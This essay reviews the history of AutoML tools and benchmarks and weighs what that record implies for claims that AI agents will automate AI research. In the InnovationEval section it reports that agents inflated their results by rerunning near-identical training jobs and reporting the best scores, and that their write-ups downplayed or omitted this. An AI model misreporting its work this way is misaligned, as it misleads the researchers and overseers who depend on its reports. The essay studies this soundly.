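Auto-WEKA reduced combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization (CASH) to ordinary tuning by treating the algorithm itself as one more hyperparameter, on which all the others depend. It used SMAC and TPE, which can both handle such dependencies, to search all 39 classification methods in WEKA, a free software package. On 21 datasets, the combined search often did much better than standard ways of choosing an algorithm and tuning it.

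SMAC also saves time by testing each candidate on one part of the data at a time. Suppose the best candidate so far has errors of 12%, 14% and 13% on three parts. If a challenger has an error of 20% on the first part, SMAC drops it after one training run instead of three.

auto-sklearn, from 2015, applies the same idea to a popular Python library, but it doesn't start its search from nothing. Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022), in *AMLB*, describe how it compares a new table with 208 earlier datasets on 38 measured features. It takes the 25 most similar datasets and first tries the pipelines that worked best on them. (A pipeline is a sequence of steps, such as filling in missing values, rescaling columns and fitting a model.) This puts Rice's algorithm selection to practical use as a way to choose starting points.

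After the search, auto-sklearn combines models it has already trained. It repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the combined validation score, and may add the same model more than once. If it adds a forest three times and a linear model once, the forest's predictions get three quarters of the weight.

*Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (2020) simplified the warm start by replacing the comparison of datasets with a fixed list of pipelines. It also stopped poor runs early, and it did substantially better in ten minutes than the first version did in an hour.

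TPOT instead uses genetic programming to evolve pipelines represented as trees. One branch might rescale the columns, another might keep only the most informative ones, and a random forest at the root might use both results. Selection favours pipelines that are simple as well as accurate. Erickson and colleagues point out that many randomly assembled pipelines do not work at all, wasting the time spent on them.

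### Stacking instead of searching

AutoGluon normally skips the search. It trains a short, fixed list of models with preset hyperparameters and puts its effort into combining them.

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 borrowers and wants to predict defaults. AutoGluon splits the borrowers into five groups of 200. It trains a random forest five times, each time on 800 borrowers, and predicts the outcomes of the other 200. Every borrower therefore gets a prediction from a forest that was not trained on their record. AutoGluon does the same with a neural network and adds both sets of predictions to the table as new columns.

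| Borrower | Income | Forest's prediction | Network's prediction | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 70% | 30% | Yes |
| B | High | 70% | 30% | No |

Averaging the two predictions gives 50% for both borrowers. A second layer of models, trained on the enlarged table, can learn that the forest is more reliable for low incomes and the network for high ones. It can learn this only because the table still contains the income column, which many earlier stacking methods left out at this stage. A final step weights the second-layer models as auto-sklearn does.

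The five-way split is essential. A forest's predictions are almost perfect for the borrowers it trained on, so a second layer trained on those predictions would give the forest far too much weight.

Erickson and colleagues removed AutoGluon's components one after another. On a scale where 0 is the best result on each dataset and 1 the worst, the average loss rose from 0.17 to 0.22 without repeated splits, and to 0.52 when they also removed the second layer. It then rose to 0.72 without the five-way split and 0.82 without the neural network. They note that competitors on Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests, already knew many of these techniques. With AutoGluon, anyone who could write three lines of code could use them.

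### Google's cloud service

Cloud AutoML began with image recognition. Customers uploaded labelled pictures through a drag-and-drop page, and the service trained a model using architecture search and transfer learning. Disney used it to label products by character and colour, and the Zoological Society of London hoped to use it to identify animals in millions of camera-trap photographs. Google later added services for text, video and tables.

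According to Google Cloud's list of discontinued features, the company closed the original image and table services in July 2024 and moved customers to Vertex AI, its newer platform. It stopped training new AutoML text models for classification, entity extraction and sentiment analysis in September 2024, shut down the existing ones in June 2025, and closed the video service a month later. Google directed text and video customers to its Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Migrating to Gemini* describes Gemini as better at understanding language than the AutoML text model, generally cheaper, and able to take on a new task from a prompt.

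### Competitions and benchmarks

The ChaLearn challenges, held from 2015, were the first large test of full automation. According to *Automated Machine Learning* (2020), the entries ran in the cloud without human intervention, on equal hardware and under fixed time limits. auto-sklearn won two of the challenges, although its developers had customised it for both. Most entries failed on at least some datasets, for instance by running out of memory.

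Gijsbers and colleagues compared nine tools on 104 tasks, giving each run one or four hours on an eight-core machine. AutoGluon had the best average rank in almost every setting and TPOT the worst. The strongest baseline was a random forest with one tuned hyperparameter, meant to imitate a person's typical first attempt. Only AutoGluon and LightAutoML, a tool designed for financial firms, ranked significantly above the baselines in every setting. The benchmark is good evidence that the best tools beat a quick first attempt, but it does not compare them with an expert's finished work.

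Extra time brought only small gains, though in an earlier test by Erickson and colleagues, AutoGluon did better with four hours than with one on 30 of 38 datasets. Gijsbers and colleagues suspect that the search spaces limited the other tools. A longer search will not help if the best result requires stacking and the tool cannot stack.

Erickson and colleagues entered six AutoML tools in 11 past Kaggle contests to compare them with human competitors, allowing four hours of training for each entry. The averages cover only the seven contests in which every tool worked. The last column comes from a separate benchmark.

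| Tool | Average share of teams beaten (%) | Failures on 39 benchmark datasets |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon | 70 | 1 |
| Google's AutoML Tables | 63 | 14 |
| H2O AutoML | 51 | 8 |
| auto-sklearn | 48 | 6 |
| TPOT | 47 | 5 |
| Auto-WEKA | 21 | 6 |

The claim about beating 99% of data scientists refers to AutoGluon's two best contests, in which it would have placed 42nd of 3,505 teams and 39th of 2,920. Its average of 70% is a better guide to how it would do on a new problem. Even that may overstate the tools' ability, because many Kaggle entries are casual and a good share do not beat a simple baseline, as Gijsbers and colleagues point out. The results were also several years old, so the human teams had used older methods. The contests are therefore a poor measure of how far the tools were from a serious expert in 2020, but the tools plainly had not caught up with the best experts.

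*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that its developers keep updating, compares individual models instead of whole tools. It began with 16 models and 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053, and needed about 25 million training runs. Neural networks and pretrained models such as TabPFN matched or outperformed boosted trees. *Position* (2026), which uses the benchmark to examine claims of record performance, repeats one of TabArena's main findings, that getting the best performance from a model requires combining several versions of it with different hyperparameters. This supports AutoGluon's emphasis on combining models over finding a single best one.

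### The rest of the work

Rachel Thomas, who taught a free online course in deep learning, objected in 2018 that choosing a model is a small part of a machine-learning project. She counted more than 30 possible steps and named data cleaning as one of the most time-consuming. She argued that architecture is hardly ever the hardest part and that most people can reuse a network someone else designed. She accepted that AutoML could help with model selection and provide a quick baseline, but she preferred models with fewer settings to tune and tools that help people decide, such as a chart for reading off a good learning rate.

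A little arithmetic shows why this matters for Dean's suggestion. If model selection takes a share *p* of the work and a tool makes it *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If model selection takes up 20% of a project's time, making it a hundred times faster makes the whole project only about 1.25 times as fast, and no amount of computing power can improve on that.

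The best reply is that the time a step takes an expert doesn't measure how much a tool helps people who lack the expertise. A step that takes an expert one day in 20 can stop a small firm with no expert altogether, and a tool that handles it makes the project possible. The tools have also taken over some of the other steps. AutoGluon, for example, detects whether each column contains numbers, categories, dates or text, and handles missing values automatically.

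This reply only partly answers Thomas. Contests and benchmarks supply a table with a target column and a measure of success, so they start after someone has decided what to predict and collected the data. A tool's rank on Kaggle therefore does not show whether it can do that earlier work.

Evidence suggests that practitioners have partly adopted AutoML. Gijsbers and colleagues cite a 2021 survey in which 69% of 307 practitioners had at least partly adopted automated model selection and tuning. That figure could include people who automated very little, and it does not show how much work the tools saved. Doris Xin and colleagues interviewed AutoML users for a 2021 study and concluded that developers should aim for a partnership between person and tool instead of full automation.

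### Agents that write the whole program

Language-model agents challenge Thomas's argument more strongly because they can also write code for many of the other steps. An agent reads a description of the task, writes a program that cleans the data and trains a model, runs it, and revises it based on the score or error message. Unlike TPOT, which can only combine parts from a fixed list, an agent can use any method it can program.

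AutoML researchers have taken up the idea. At a July 2026 summer school held by the European AI research network ELLIS, Joaquin Vanschoren, a co-author of the benchmark by Gijsbers and colleagues, said that "the future of AutoML is agentic". Niki van Stein predicted that researchers would stop competing to build the best Bayesian optimisation algorithm and instead compete to build the best generator of such algorithms.

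A common test for these agents is MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024. It consists of 75 past Kaggle contests and measures how often an agent's score would have earned a medal. In a contest with at least 1,000 teams, a medal requires finishing in the top 10%. The best agent at release, which used OpenAI's model o1-preview, earned medals in 16.9% of the contests. ML-Master reached 29.3% in 2025, and its successor reached 56.4% in January 2026.

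The contests include images, text and sound as well as tables, so the rise shows progress on a much wider range of problems than AutoGluon handles. The comparison with people is loose, because OpenAI had to create new test sets for many of the contests and the models may have been trained on winning solutions. MLE-bench also supplies the data and the measure of success, so it doesn't test whether agents can handle the parts of a project that come before a contest begins.

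### How the claims turned out

The technical claims were largely right. Neural networks designed other neural networks within search spaces that people had defined, and the results matched or slightly beat the best human designs on some standard tests. NASNet's lead of 1.2 percentage points on ImageNet supports Feldman's headline only if "surpasses" refers to that score rather than to an expert's job.

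Pichai's forecast did not come true as he worded it. By 2022, few developers had reason to design a new network, because those who needed a model for images or text could adapt an existing one, as Thomas had pointed out. His broader aim of giving people without a PhD models for their own needs was achieved in a different way. Someone who wants to sort customer complaints can now describe the categories to a language model, and Google replaced its own AutoML text service with one.

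Computing power replaced expertise much better when developers used it once, to pretrain a model that many users shared, than when it went into a new search for each problem, as Dean wanted. For tables, techniques borrowed from Kaggle competitors helped more than longer searches did. Frank Hutter's work followed the same shift, from co-writing *Auto-WEKA* in 2012 to giving a keynote on pretrained models for tables at the 2026 summer school.

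Google's promise to businesses with little expertise partly held up. Its service for tabular data beat 63% of Kaggle teams on average without manual work, but it failed on 14 of 39 benchmark datasets. Nobody can check Gartner's figure of 40%, because Gartner never defined the tasks. Gartner's warning that advanced projects would still need a data scientist fits how the tools of those years performed. Whether it also holds for agents depends on whether they can do the work that Kaggle contests leave out.

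## What the record implies for AI systems that do AI research

Leading AI companies say that they are building automated AI researchers: agents that would think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. Some people made similar claims for AutoML in 2017, and a sceptic can argue from what happened next:

1. AutoML was a serious attempt to automate AI research.
2. Its gains stayed mostly inside search spaces that people had drawn, and simple baselines often matched them.
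3. Language-model agents are like AutoML in the respects that matter.
4. People should therefore discount claims that agents will automate AI research.

This is an argument by analogy, so most of the disagreement is about how alike the two cases are.

### The part of research that AutoML covered

AutoML was a serious effort. Google's first controller search used 22,400 GPU-days, and researchers published more than a thousand papers on architecture search in two years. The computation was small by later standards, though, since training one large language model now takes far more energy than such a search did.

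AutoML's aim was also narrower than automating research. A research project begins with choosing a question and deciding what would count as an answer. AutoML systems started after people had done both and written a program to score the candidates. Even AutoML-Zero searched for programs that did well on tasks its developers had picked. The history shows how far automation got with one part of research, finding the candidate with the best score, but it contains almost no evidence about the other parts because hardly anyone tried to automate them.

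### Gains inside human-drawn spaces

The claim about limited gains is well supported for architecture search. In the DARTS space, random cells that followed two simple rules matched the best searched cells. The claim is weaker for other branches of AutoML, since nearly every team in the 2020 tuning competition beat random search, and Google DeepMind's learned update rule outperformed published methods on games outside its training set.

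Architecture search gained little, partly because people had already filled its search spaces with good designs and partly because it could not search outside them. An AI agent that can write any code doesn't necessarily have either limit, so whether agents resemble AutoML depends on how they use that ability.

### Agents against older tuning methods

The most direct comparison of agents with older tuning methods uses autoresearch, a setup that Andrej Karpathy published. In it, a language model edits the file that trains a much smaller language model, runs the training for a few minutes, reads the score and tries another edit. Ferreira and colleagues tested agents and the older methods under the same limits. Some agents could set only the 14 hyperparameters that the older methods tuned, while others could rewrite the code.

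| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte (lower is better) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | – | about 0.991 | – |
| Agent with Qwen3.5 27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5 27B | any code in the file | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | any code in the file | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
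| TPE | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Centaur (hybrid) with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

Ferreira and colleagues write that the agent with Opus 4.6 fell short of TPE, but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between runs, so the two effectively tied. A tie is still a modest result for the agent, because Opus 4.6 has learned from a large body of published work on training language models, and TPE is a method from 2011 that uses no knowledge of them.

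The agent that could set only the 14 hyperparameters did worse than random search. It changed their values too little between trials, moving about a seventh as far as TPE did. Two other methods based on language models ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, about as often as random search, although they had access to all their earlier failures. The small and medium-sized models that ran these methods are evidently weak at keeping track of many numerical results.

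Centaur combines a language model with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that keeps a running estimate of where good settings lie. CMA-ES proposes every trial. In 30% of trials, the language model receives that estimate, along with the best and most recent results, and nearly always replaces the proposal. With Opus 4.6, Centaur improved on the default by about a fifth more than TPE did. The evidence for this lead is thin because it rests on three runs and on the best of four versions. The other three versions, which used different language models, scored 0.9763 to 0.9767, hardly better than TPE.

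Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, drew a more favourable conclusion from 10,469 experiments. Agents based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 27 days designing networks to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in performance, and hyperparameters within an architecture explained the other 6%. Li takes this as evidence that the agents were really searching over architectures.

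The 94% reflects the available options more than the agents' skill. V-JEPA 2, one of the six pretrained networks on offer, was trained on video and did far better than the networks trained on still images, so architecture would explain most of the variation whoever was choosing. Random search would also find V-JEPA 2 quickly, since 50 random draws would include it about eight times.

Comparing the agents with random search is a better test. After 50 experiments, the agents' best network had an average precision of 0.985, against 0.965 for random search. After 100, random search had reached 0.975 and the agents had not improved, which halved the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the paper's list of the best configurations gives a top score of only 0.9245, which must come from a different measurement. Li, who developed the software that ran the agents, also tested TPE, but let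 it choose only among configurations the agents had already proposed. The study therefore can't show whether the agents would beat TPE in a fair comparison.

Li's agents searched a space much like those used in architecture search. Li describes it as 108,000 combinations of pretrained networks, encoders, training settings and other options. The agents' knowledge gave them a head start, much as auto-sklearn gets one from its record of earlier datasets.

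The analogy with AutoML holds well on tasks of this sort. Agents start with useful knowledge, but a good numerical method, or simply a longer random search, removes much or all of that advantage.

### Rediscovering a published method

The older methods are strongest at tuning, so tuning may be an unfair test of agents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test called InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It measures whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one that human researchers have recently published and the agent has never seen.

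The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Two agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol produced a small improvement over a strong baseline, apparently by copying earlier methods. On a generous count, its method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. At similar training times, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

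Both agents overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best scores. This inflates results in the same way as training one network with many seeds and reporting only the best. Fable 5's transcript describes its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up did not mention its own reruns.

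Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. They also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

The test is demanding because Epoch AI picked SDPO, a method its inventors had already shown to work, whereas many human projects produce nothing publishable. An agent that scores 15% of a proven success therefore isn't necessarily worth 15% of an average researcher. The test also covers only one method. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

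### Answering an open research question

InnovationEval still gives the agent a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score too, using what they call a shadow evaluation. They found two teams who had submitted papers to the NeurIPS conference but had not yet made them public. They gave each team's research question to an agent, then asked members of that team to review what the agent wrote. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about how a model like TabPFN could detect that new data differ from the data it was given.

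Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days with $3,000 of credit for the model and additional GPU time. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on TabPFN scored 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers objected to arbitrary choices of data, weak experiments and nearly unreadable prose.

The agents proposed hypotheses similar to those the human teams had started with, then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both used less than half of their credit for the model. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

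The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. But Kirgis and colleagues found similar failures when they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, those in the shadow evaluations did not hide or misrepresent results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, possibly because they had no single number to raise. If so, the inflated scores come partly from the test's format, and people who run searches by hand face the same temptation.

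Shadow evaluations support the sceptic in one respect, because the agents failed at work that AutoML never attempted. But the agents were able to abandon a bad research question, which a search over cells cannot do with any amount of computing power. They did this badly, though they may get better at it as models improve.

### Agents as a different kind of system

People who reject the analogy argue that agents differ from AutoML in kind, because agents can write any program and draw on the published literature. The engineering in the shadow evaluations is good evidence for this. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to remove only one obstacle, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted beforehand that the agents would get stuck on errors. In Li's experiments,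 a language model diagnosed crashes and proposed repairs, and 52 of 64 repairs worked the first time. Older AutoML tools had no comparable ability and sometimes failed outright on a dataset.

To improve an architecture search, researchers had to redesign the search or its space, whereas an agent can get better at many tasks at once when a company releases a new model. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, a code-editing agent made no progress with a model of 0.8 billion weights but equalled TPE with Opus 4.6. Kirgis and colleagues list several tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including training a small GPT-2-style model quickly. In the earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, the best human program for a similar task was nine times as fast as the agents' program.

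METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this progress with "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's chart of these horizons with much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons themselves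 wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

No architecture search improved nearly that fast, so AutoML's modest gains are a poor basis for predicting how much agents will improve. But most of the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, and many newer tests of agents also use such tasks. Each of the 36 tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) comes with a working but deliberately poor starting program and an automatic check. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), the evaluator returns a single performance score for each attempt. People still chose the problem and the measure of success, as they did for AutoML.

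METR also tested models on tasks that need more judgement, and they did worse. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Performance on everyday work may also lag behind benchmark performance. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with horizons from internal OpenAI and Google data. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are too large to ignore, though their exact values are uncertain because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of ability.

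Agents differ in kind from AutoML, most clearly in engineering. They are not limited to a fixed list of options, as AutoML was, but they have not yet shown that they can work without a person to pose the problem and judge the answer.

### Partial automation

Another objection is that agents can matter without replacing researchers. If they speed up many parts of the work, the gains add up even when people still pose the research questions.

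AutoML has produced small gains of this kind, such as AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time. Ten independent improvements of 5% compound to a gain of about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). But independence is a strong assumption. Primer's saving looked much smaller against a Transformer that already had other improvements, because several of the changes had similar effects.

The best outside evidence on the combined effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After eleven weeks at the company, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate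 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, on these estimates, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

METR's estimate is uncertain for other reasons too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the central figure of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help competitors.

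Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's models, which may share the blind spots of the model they are rating. In InnovationEval, agents' descriptions of their own work overstated what they had achieved, which is a reason to treat the estimate with caution.

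Some arithmetic shows how the two estimates could fit together. If a quarter of the work took no time at all and everything else went at its old pace, research would be only about a third faster:

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26}\approx 1.35.$$

Reaching 1.7 would also require the remaining 74% to go about 26% faster. That is plausible, because people use Claude for work they lead themselves. But the calculation assumes that the ratings measure shares of working time and that saving time always speeds up progress. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for training runs to finish, both assumptions make the figure too high.

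AutoML ran into this problem because a search had to train candidates to compare them, and training took most of the computation. Agents also have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling in speed rules out the strictest view, that extra research labour hardly helps without extra computing power. But he thinks computing power could still become a limit later, and that some improvements may appear only in larger training runs. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers cannot check METR's conclusion.

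How much partial automation can achieve also depends on what kind of work drives AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress comes from open-ended research and how much from improving well-specified measures step by step. If most of it comes from step-by-step improvement, agents could speed up AI development considerably while still writing papers that a conference would reject.

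The strongest reply to the sceptic is that partial automation is useful. The AutoML record shows that a method can save researchers a great deal of work even if it fails to replace them.

### The billion-dollar search

Gains could come gradually or in a sudden leap. In early 2020, before agents of this kind existed, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah and a commenter called Ofer argued online about whether architecture search could produce such a leap.

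Ofer suggested that a leading company might spend $1 billion on a single architecture search and produce general AI, even though no earlier system had come close. Shah replied that companies would normally try a $10 million search first, and that spending more on architecture search had so far brought only small improvements. Ofer agreed that a cheaper search would probably come first, but doubted that its result would have to be nearly as good as the larger search's, because a search that works by small improvements might succeed by luck or through a sequence of changes that no earlier search had tried.

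Shah then compared a $100 million search with a $1 billion one. The larger search could test at most ten times as many architectures, or architectures ten times as large. If the quality of random candidates is spread evenly between 0 and 1, testing 1,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the expected quality of the best one only from 0.990 to 0.999.

That calculation depends heavily on quality being evenly spread. If quality instead has no upper limit, and the chance of a candidate exceeding *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*², testing ten times as many candidates makes the best one about √10, or 3.2, times better. Rare, excellent designs make a larger search much more rewarding, but the smaller search still finds a candidate about a third as good.

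Ofer objected that real searches do not sample architectures at random, and that perhaps only one in 10¹⁰ of the architectures a search could reach would be capable of general AI. Shah answered that architectures almost as capable should be more common, perhaps one in 10⁹, so the $100 million search would find those first. Shah's argument requires nearly general designs to be easier to find than fully general ones, while Ofer's requires a search that can go from ordinary designs to general AI without an earlier, cheaper search getting most of the way.

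The evidence on architecture search supports Shah's view. AmoebaNet-A beat NASNet-A by only 0.1 percentage points at about the same size, although its search used more GPU-days. Nothing in the field's later history resembles a leap. But Ofer's argument also covered a billion-dollar run that trains one huge network, and AutoML provides little evidence about that. Time horizons have so far grown by repeated doublings, with many models along the way, which also looks closer to Shah's view.

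Gradual progress can still be fast, so Shah's argument, even if correct, does not rule out a speed-up like the one Lifland and colleagues forecast. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they all now expect that by the end of 2027 a company would probably prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI. Their forecast does not depend on one lucky search. They base it partly on METR's estimate and on models of how automation feeds back into research.

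### How much to discount

AutoML is a single earlier case and differs from agents in important ways, so it should move a forecast only slightly. Suppose someone gives even odds that agents will automate most AI research within some period. If the analogy holds, AutoML's disappointing record might be twice as likely in a world where the forecast fails. If it doesn't hold, the record is equally likely either way. A person who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the analogy holds should multiply the odds against the forecast by

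$$0.25\times 2+0.75\times 1=1.25,$$

which lowers the probability from 50% to about 44%. These inputs are only illustrative, but a much larger discount would require either more confidence in the analogy or a stronger reading of AutoML's failures.

The record matters far more when someone claims that an agent has found a better model or training method. Many gains claimed for architecture search shrank when researchers compared them with random search or a better training recipe, or repeated the runs. Agents' results can shrink for the same reasons, as the tie with TPE and the reruns in InnovationEval show. A fair test would give the agent and an older method the same computation, run each with several seeds and score their final choices on data that neither has used.

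Claims that AI is speeding up a company's research need different evidence, such as how long projects take with and without agents. Outsiders can rarely collect it. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic, but its readers still have to trust its conclusions without seeing the main evidence for them.
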